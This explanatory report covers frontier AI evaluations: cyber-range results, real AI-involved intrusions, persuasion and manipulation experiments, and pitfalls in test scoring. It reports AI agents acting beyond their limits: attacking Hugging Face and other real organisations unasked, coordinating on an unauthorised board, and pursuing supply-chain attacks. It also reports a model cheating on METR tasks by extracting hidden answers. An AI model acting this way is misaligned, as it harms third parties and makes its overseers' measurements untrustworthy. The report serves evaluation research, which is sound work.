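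The 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were below 7%, three or more successes would be very unlikely, and if it were above 65%, three or fewer would be. For 6 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two results directly. If two equally good models had 10 runs each and 9 successes in total, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time.

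AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%. At its limit of 100 million tokens per run, those 80 runs could use up to 8 billion tokens.

There is other evidence that models improved in these months. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes it as the first to complete both ranges. Performance also jumped in AISI's tests of single skills. AISI regards these gains as a by-product of general progress in reasoning, coding and working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If AISI is right, other developers' models should show similar gains even if nobody trains them to attack networks.

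### Zero Energy

The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

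Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate areas for office work, management and research. The protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual computers for malicious activity. The models started without login details and had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research area.

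AISI didn't plant a route to this goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another outlet's summary, that NCSC's reviewers had found no complete route. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
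|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short another run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median time was almost three times as long, although several headlines gave the model's time as five hours.

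These results are much clearer than those on The Last Ones. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate is 74% to 100%. Even if Sol had failed only three times, chance alone would split successes and failures this cleanly between it and GPT-6.2 Astra in only 1 of 455 cases. But all the runs took place on one network, so they show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably solve Zero Energy, but not what share of similar networks it could take over. One run on each of twelve different networks would give better evidence of that share.

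AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the protected services, design experiments to test them, combine what they learned on different machines, and build or repair their own tools. It hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. One reason may be that those ranges had a planted route, which a model could follow without doing research.

### How much did the set-up help?

The most serious problem is a fault in the simulated network's router. AISI had intended the models to break into the outward-facing computers first. The fault let them reach protected internal servers directly from their starting machine, though still without login details. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", meaning the attacker already has a foothold.

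Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the models could have got into the network from outside. It's also unclear how much the fault affects the claim that nobody knew of a route. NCSC reviewed a design, but the models attacked the network AISI built, which had a weakness that wasn't in the design. Real networks have mistakes like this too, but the test might have been harder with the fault corrected. In the next version, AISI plans to strengthen the isolation and test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

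Help Net Security lists several other conditions that made the attack easier:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that restrict cyber attacks in the public versions of the models.
- The software that watched the computers was automatic. No security team, human or AI, investigated alerts or shut the attacker out.
- Some Windows protections for login details were off, because they didn't work well inside a simulated computer.
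- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The goal was narrow. A real attacker might also have to find valuable files, copy them out or stay hidden for months.

Other differences from a real company could have made the attack easier or harder. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Cloud services add protections, but also accounts and settings that an attacker can abuse. Zero Energy also had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old computers. The NCSC says the network may have been more secure than those of many real companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

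The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The results do set a minimum for these conditions, but not necessarily for success against real companies, because a defended network without the router fault could have stopped the same models.

AISI also didn't measure how much a model helps human attackers, who might use it for the tedious parts of an attack and take over when it gets stuck.

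### What NCSC concluded

Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation. He considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could take over some share of British company networks without human help, but he doesn't regard Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

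This judgement rests partly on the security NCSC commonly finds in real organisations. A model could do a lot of damage without defeating the best-protected companies if many others are easier targets than Zero Energy. NCSC advises organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to install security updates within hours rather than days.

Haigh also expects these attacks to be detectable, Diario TI reports, which helps only if the defenders react in time.

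### What would change with active defenders?

No published range result seems to show one of these models facing a security team that could respond. In April, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has automatic protection but no real-time incident response. The best related evidence is Irregular's test of evasion, in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about half the time and did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

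Speed would matter much more if defenders were present. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. The chance that an attack lasting *t* hours finishes first is then 0.9^*t*. That is about 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median time of 42.6 hours, about 20% for GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours, and about 57% for the fastest run. Both models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra could be a much greater danger to a company with a moderately good security team.

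The real difference could be smaller. A model that works faster may also set off more alarms, and both models might have worked more slowly if detection had been penalized. A good team of defenders could also block one route without removing the intruder. To find out, evaluators would have to run the same model against the same network with and without defenders, and record whether it succeeds and how soon the defenders notice it.

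### What real intrusions add

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

This was strong evidence that a model could help with attacks on real, defended organisations, months before any model had completed The Last Ones. But the attack still involved human help, since people chose the targets, built the system around Claude and approved key steps. The 80% to 90% figure doesn't show whether the campaign could have worked without them. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work. Outsiders couldn't check much of this, because Anthropic published few technical details.

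The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is better evidence of what agents can do alone, because nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack the company. According to Forrester's *An AI Security Facepalm*, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which refused fewer cyber requests than usual.

METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test answers. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

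Sol took part in breaking into a real company and then failed the Zero Energy range in every attempt. A model's failure on one hard range is therefore poor evidence that it can't help breach a real organisation. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because the attack also involved a stronger model and hundreds of agents. But a single agent's result on a range could underestimate what a large group of agents can do.

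The incident also provides a little evidence about detection. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it within days, but too late to stop the agents from getting in, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI only found out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software published by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Several models from two developers have now broken into real organisations during tests, so the Hugging Face incident is hard to dismiss as a freak event.

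These accidents are unusually well documented because the developer has a record of everything its agents did, which investigators of criminal attacks rarely have. In November 2026 an attack disrupted online services at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. The prime minister said it appeared to have involved AI tools, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government hadn't named the tools or completed a forensic investigation. It isn't yet clear whether AI made the attack possible or only saved the attackers time.

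NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Part of this rise could come from victims and investigators looking harder for signs of AI. NCSC found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses and that AI gave attackers no abilities ordinary criminals lacked, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. This may still be a serious problem for organisations with weak security, since attackers who once ignored them can now afford to target them.

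Incident reports can show that an attack works against real defences, including the initial break-in, which AISI's ranges have skipped. Evaluators can't calculate a success rate from these reports, because most failed and undetected attacks are missing. Ten reported intrusions could be the result of 20 attempts or 20,000. On a range, evaluators can count the attempts, compare two models on the same network and make sure that no person helps. Incident reports may be most useful for choosing what to add to ranges next, such as many agents working together or a start from outside the network.

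### Unrequested attacks also measure propensity

An ordinary cyber range mostly measures ability, because the evaluators tell the model to attack. An unrequested attack also depends on the model's propensity to act outside its instructions. In Hugging Face's case, that propensity is at least as worrying as the ability, since equally able models that stayed within their instructions would have done no harm.

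AISI reports that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It later investigated why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install.

AISI also tests for this behaviour in simulations. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's cyber filters, completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as The Next Web reported in September. These rates combine two things:

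chance of a completed attack = chance of trying × chance of success after trying

If both models always succeeded when they tried, Astra tried more than four times as often. If both instead tried in 40% of runs (an invented figure), Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%. A developer would need different remedies in the two cases, because training a model to stay within its instructions could reduce the number of attempts but not the chance that an attempt succeeds.

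## How strongly can AI systems change what people believe and do?

A conversation of about ten minutes with a leading AI system moves people's political opinions by roughly 9 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. In text-based experiments, AI has changed opinions more than champion debaters did and raised more money than professional fundraisers. But most of the change in opinion disappears within months, and nobody has measured how such conversations affect the opinions of a whole population.

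Evaluators can test hacking on simulated computers, but a persuasion test needs people who might change their minds. The main worry is that somebody could use a model for propaganda or fraud. A model might also persuade the people who oversee it to make a bad decision. Nearly all the experiments are about misuse by people, and most are about politics.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers evidence and leaves the person free to weigh it. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts a model that gives someone facts for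 a health decision with one that frightens them into a harmful choice.

Evaluators can't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion just by measuring people's opinions before and after a conversation. Someone whose support for a policy rises from 40 to 60 may have learned something true or believed a lie. To measure manipulation, evaluators also have to examine how the model argued.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes conversations in which GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their own conspiracy theories by about 21%. A test that treated every change of mind as dangerous would penalize models for useful effects like this one.

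Manipulation isn't always easy to identify. Suppose 8 of the 30 claims a model makes in a conversation are false. By Akbulut and colleagues' definition, this is manipulation only if the model misled the person deliberately, which is hard to establish.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most researchers recruit people online and ask them to rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agree with a statement. They randomly assign some people to a model that argues for the statement and others to a comparison group, which may chat with a model about something unrelated. Everyone then answers the question again.

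Suppose both groups start at an average of 45, and the persuasion group ends at 57 while the comparison group ends at 47. The persuasion group rose by 12 points, but the comparison group rose by 2 without any persuasion, so the effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points.

An average effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and nobody else moved. It doesn't mean that 10% of people switched sides, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees.

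These experiments need many people because opinions vary widely. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), comparing two groups of 100 gives a margin of error of about 7 points. Groups of 1,000 reduce it to about 2 points. Researchers can reduce it further by taking each person's first answer into account.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, led by researchers at UK AISI and Oxford. In total, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

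Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computing power. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The two were thought to be about the same size, so the gain probably came from a change in post-training. On the fitted trend, a model would need about 160 times as much computing power to gain as much from size alone.

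The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for open-source models but only about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones. A small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone with limited resources could therefore build a fairly persuasive model without going through a large developer's safeguards.

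Personalisation made little difference. Giving models information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point.

An earlier experiment found a much larger benefit. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. Without that information, the odds were 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant.

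These figures aren't directly comparable, because one study reports odds and the other points. The debate study had only 150 debates per condition, so its estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 26% to 161%. The larger study is better evidence about the methods it tested, but a better use of personal data could still have a larger effect. Personal data may also add little to a conversation because people explain their views as they talk.

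### Facts, true and false

Giving people a lot of information was the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments, ahead of storytelling and appeals to people's moral values. Models told to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

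Many of the claims were false. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

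| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (calculated) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

People in the most persuasive conditions therefore heard about seven times as many false claims, but also more than three times as many true ones.

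The false claims may be a by-product of saying more rather than the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it didn't become more persuasive. But this is a weak test of whether false claims persuade people, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments, first published as a preprint in June 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The participants weren't told whether they were talking with a person or a model.

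The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers also recruited 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

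| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect clearly above the AI average.

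Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their effect rose by 1 point, which could easily be chance, and was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

The AI no longer did better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to close to the debaters' message length and reply time. Without the limits, the AI had averaged 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. With the limits, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

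This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from writing more and faster, but weaker evidence that the number of claims explains it, since the limits also changed the length and pace of the conversation. The result may not carry over to speech, because people speak much faster than they type. The organisers also disabled copy and paste, so the debaters couldn't use prepared passages as a real campaigner could.

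Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other side had lied or made things up.

### Getting people to act

People lose no money by changing an opinion on a questionnaire. In the fourth experiment, participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a company that had raised £824,297 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what donations achieve.

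People who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the comparison group, and people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. On these figures, the AI was about 3.2 times as effective.

The gap of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the AI would be almost 11 times as effective at the lower end and about 2.3 times at the upper end. The experiment also concerned a pound that people had only just received, and canvassers presumably raise most of their money by talking to people rather than typing.

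In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments had 14,779 participants, who had to enter their name and email address on a separate website to sign. Talking with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

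The models that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so opinions and actions may still be related. A comparison of strategies in the second experiment is more convincing. Giving information about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies.

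One explanation is that opinions changed mostly among people who didn't support the cause, while signing increased mostly among people who already did. A campaign could therefore use AI to mobilise supporters without changing many minds, and a study of opinions alone would miss this.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

In Google DeepMind's experiments, Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements.

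Two versions of the model had a hidden goal, one with instructions to use manipulative tactics and the other with instructions not to deceive anyone. The comparison group read information cards, which were also one-sided. These experiments therefore measure whether the model did better than biased text, not the full effect of talking with it.

An AI judge checked the model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appealing to fear or guilt, making false promises and creating a false sense of urgency. In the policy conversations, it found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model had been told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model had only been given a goal.

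Using more of these tactics didn't reliably change more minds. On policy, both versions did better than the cards on most measures and didn't differ significantly from each other. The manipulative version did better than the other version on one measure in finance and one in health. The model had its strongest effects in finance and its weakest in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on health may have made the model less engaging. If so, the health result partly reflects safeguards rather than ability.

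Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's minds. The model may use such appeals more when someone is already resisting, so this doesn't prove that they backfire. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict the results in another well.

### When one model persuades another

Some evaluators replace the human participant with a second model that simulates a user. This is much cheaper and exposes no one to manipulation, so evaluators can run thousands of conversations on subjects that would be unethical to test on people.

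Results from simulated users are weaker evidence because no person's beliefs change. A model playing a sceptical voter may give in because its training made it agreeable, or hold out because it was instructed to. It has no money to lose and no lasting opinion that researchers can measure again a month later. Simulated users can also change how the persuading model behaves. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in those with real people.

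Simulations could still be useful if researchers checked them against results from human participants. The 2025 experiments used a kind of simulated audience, a model that selected persuasive replies, and it made open-source models more persuasive to real people. But this model had been trained on tens of thousands of conversations in which changes in opinion were measured, and it helped the leading models much less.

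Other tests record only whether a model tries to persuade, which reflects its willingness and safeguards, not how well its arguments work on people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that four models tested in August 2025 almost always tried to persuade on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and did so less often on clearly harmful topics.

### Would the effects last and spread?

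The participants were paid to take part, and most people don't spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a chatbot. In the 2025 experiments, participants could leave after two exchanges and still get their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that many found the conversation interesting, but they had already chosen to take a paid survey, whereas people who get a text message from a campaign can ignore it.

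The effects also fade. A month after talking with GPT-4o, people in the 2025 study still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer experiments, and 2,782 answered the political questions 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations when they offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

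Changes in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the effect disappeared every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 15% remained. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues. The lasting effect also makes it less likely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

The fading of AI's persuasive effects matters less if a campaign reaches people just before they vote. People might also talk with AI many times, but researchers haven't yet tested whether the effects of those conversations add up.

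The effect on a whole population depends mostly on how many people have such conversations. As a rough calculation:

average change = share of people reached × initial effect × share of the effect that remains

Suppose a campaign reaches 2% of voters and shifts their opinions by 12 points, and 40% of that shift remains on election day. The average opinion among all voters would then change by about 0.1 points. If a widely used chatbot reached half of all voters with the same argument, the change would be 2.4 points. Both figures describe opinions rather than votes, and opposing campaigns might partly cancel each other out. Some of these people would also have heard similar arguments elsewhere.

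There is little evidence on which of these cases is more realistic. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week. Nobody has measured how much either changes opinions across a country.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. In April 2025 the company removed it from the list and didn't keep it as a subject for further research. OpenAI explained that its rules already ban using its products to manipulate political views, and that it builds safeguards to support the ban.

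Persuasion also seems to fit badly with the new framework's requirement that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because changing public opinion would probably take many conversations and people could respond during that time. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider question for society and regulators.

Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the change in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He had considered including persuasion one of the best features of the original framework, partly because other companies' frameworks lacked it.

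Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation, out of concern that people could misuse a model to change beliefs and behaviour in important situations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says a model reaches this threshold if it can change beliefs and behaviour in such situations systematically and substantially, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't say how many points of opinion change would count as substantial.

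The two companies may disagree less about the danger than their decisions suggest. Google also argues that harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, and uses this to justify less expensive security for the model's weights. But it still considers the ability to manipulate people worth testing before release.

Google's case for continuing to test persuasion is stronger than the case for stopping. Experiments with people can measure reasonably well how persuasive a model is, and a ban on political manipulation doesn't provide that information. The case for treating persuasion as a severe risk is weaker, because the measured effects mostly fade and nobody has shown that they add up to large-scale harm.

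## When is a test score misleading?

In June 2026 METR calculated three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same test runs: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending only on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Cheating tends to make a score too high, while refusals and weak elicitation make it too low. Faulty questions can make a test useless for comparing good models. Evaluators can check for most of these errors, but it's much harder to rule out that a model recognised a test and did badly on purpose.

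### How METR got three results from the same runs

METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures.

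An invented example shows why this choice matters. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It cheats in 10 attempts, and of the other 10, it succeeds in 5 and fails in 5. If β is 1, the time horizon is the length of the task multiplied by the odds of success.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for Sol (95% interval) |
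|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5 of 20 | 5.3 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 5 of 10 | 16 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | 15 of 20 | 48 hours | more than 270 hours |

The highest horizon in the example is 9 times the lowest, while METR's estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. The range of horizons widens when success falls more slowly with task length. If β were 0.5, the horizons in the example would range from 1.8 to 144 hours.

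Counting every cheating run as a failure probably underestimates Sol's programming ability, because Sol may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes overestimates it, because finding the answer doesn't show that a model can write the program, although breaking into a test environment also takes some skill.

Leaving out the cheating runs also makes the estimate too high if the model cheats mostly when an honest attempt is going badly. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

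Only the 11.3-hour estimate is in the range where METR trusts its tasks, and even that estimate's interval extends well beyond the 16-hour limit. METR instead used Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

The best check is to fix the loophole and run the task again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR thinks a task's wording influences how often models cheat. Wording had a large effect when UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside targets during simulated cyber tasks. According to OpenAI, the model did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

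### Memorised answers and tidy tasks

A model can also score too high because the answers were in its training data. The best check is to use new questions, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-6 Astra on browser flaws disclosed after its training data ended. The score fell from 100% to 39%, though stricter rules explain part of the drop.

A model with internet access may be able to look up answers it never memorised. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on SecureBio's World-Class Biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the models it was compared with had not. The correction puts Astra 8.4 points behind GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 67.6%, instead of 6. A test can reasonably allow web search, because a real user would have it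 too, but a comparison is only fair if every model has the same tools.

Tests also overstate how well a model would do in a real job when the tasks are tidier than real work, because the evaluators have already chosen a clear goal, supplied the right files and written a program to mark the result. At OpenAI, where agents work on real research, more than half of the successful tasks of 4 to 8 hours needed human help.

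The best way to check a test score is to try the model on real jobs. To look for misbehaviour, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. GPT-6 Astra took over each task at the final turn, and another AI model simulated the tools' responses. To measure how realistic the replays were, OpenAI gave a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the wrong one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Evaluators could use similar replays to measure how well models do the work.

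### Weak elicitation and small budgets

Scores are too low when evaluators fail to bring out a model's best performance. In 2024, a better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 71%, but newer models may need less help because developers train them to work as agents. Barnett and Thiergart raise this possibility but consider it very uncertain.

They also point out that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a model's full ability. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might succeed once a user supplies the missing information. The best available check is to have a second team try to beat the first team's score with different tools, prompts and extra training. If a serious attempt raises the score very little, the first score is probably close to what other users could get, at least until somebody invents a better technique.

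A small budget also lowers scores, as the token limit does in UK AISI's cyber tests and a turn limit did when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested on the recent browser flaws. Evaluators can check for this by plotting the score against the budget, as OpenAI does for different levels of reasoning effort. If the curve is still rising at the highest level tested, a bigger budget would probably raise the score. A flat curve suggests more thinking wouldn't help much, though better tools still might.

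### What happened when the same model refused less

Refusals make a raw score too low, but correcting for them can make it too high. OpenAI provided an unusually good test of this in October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved biology organisations. The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions about biology that people could misuse, so a difference between their scores shouldn't reflect a difference in knowledge.

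Infobae gives the new model's results on the tacit knowledge test, which OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Raw score | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score with refusals counted as correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The raw score was 15 points higher, or 9 more correct answers out of 60. But the adjusted score was 5 points lower, probably because the model gave wrong answers to some of the questions that Astra had refused. Counting every refusal as correct had therefore overstated what the weights could do. GPT-Rosalind-6's two scores suggest that the weights' real ability on this test is between 78% and 85%. OpenAI's threshold of 80% is inside that range, so even this much better measurement doesn't clearly show whether the model passes.

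Adjusting scores for refusals can also make a model seem to have improved when it has not. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, argues that the few large gains in Astra's biology scores are probably artifacts of this adjustment. The GPT-Rosalind-6 result makes that more plausible, at least for the tacit knowledge test. The best check is to test a version of the model that refuses almost nothing. If no such version exists, readers need the raw score and the number of refusals as well as the adjusted score.

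### Saturated tests and faulty questions

A saturated test, on which models already score near the maximum, can hide differences between them. GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the three GPT-5.6 models all scored between 95.1 and 95.6 out of 100 on HealthBench Consensus, one of OpenAI's tests of health advice. On a harder version for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, their scores ranged from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 64.7 for Astra.

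When a test is saturated, evaluators can replace it with a harder one or measure something besides success, such as how long a model takes. The two Astra models, for example, still differed in the time they took on UK AISI's Zero Energy network.

Some test questions are impossible to answer correctly because the answer key is wrong or essential information is missing. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Some of these errors may not have affected the final answer, so a perfect model might have scored more than 58% on the old version.

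Faulty questions usually lower scores and make differences between models look smaller. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 20 out of 100 questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 80, and one that correctly answers 90% of both the sound and the faulty questions scores 72, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. A model that scores 95 on this test has probably seen the wrong answers somewhere.

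The best check is for experts to audit the questions, both those that strong models get wrong and a random sample of those that models get right. Auditing only the first group would miss questions that are too easy to pass. In a programming task, for example, the marking program might accept code that doesn't fully work.

### Chance and grading errors

Chance can produce large differences when evaluators run a model only a few times, as with the ten-run results on cyber ranges. It can also produce false findings when they make many comparisons. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would give more disallowed answers than GPT-5.5 in several categories, using a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of comparisons.

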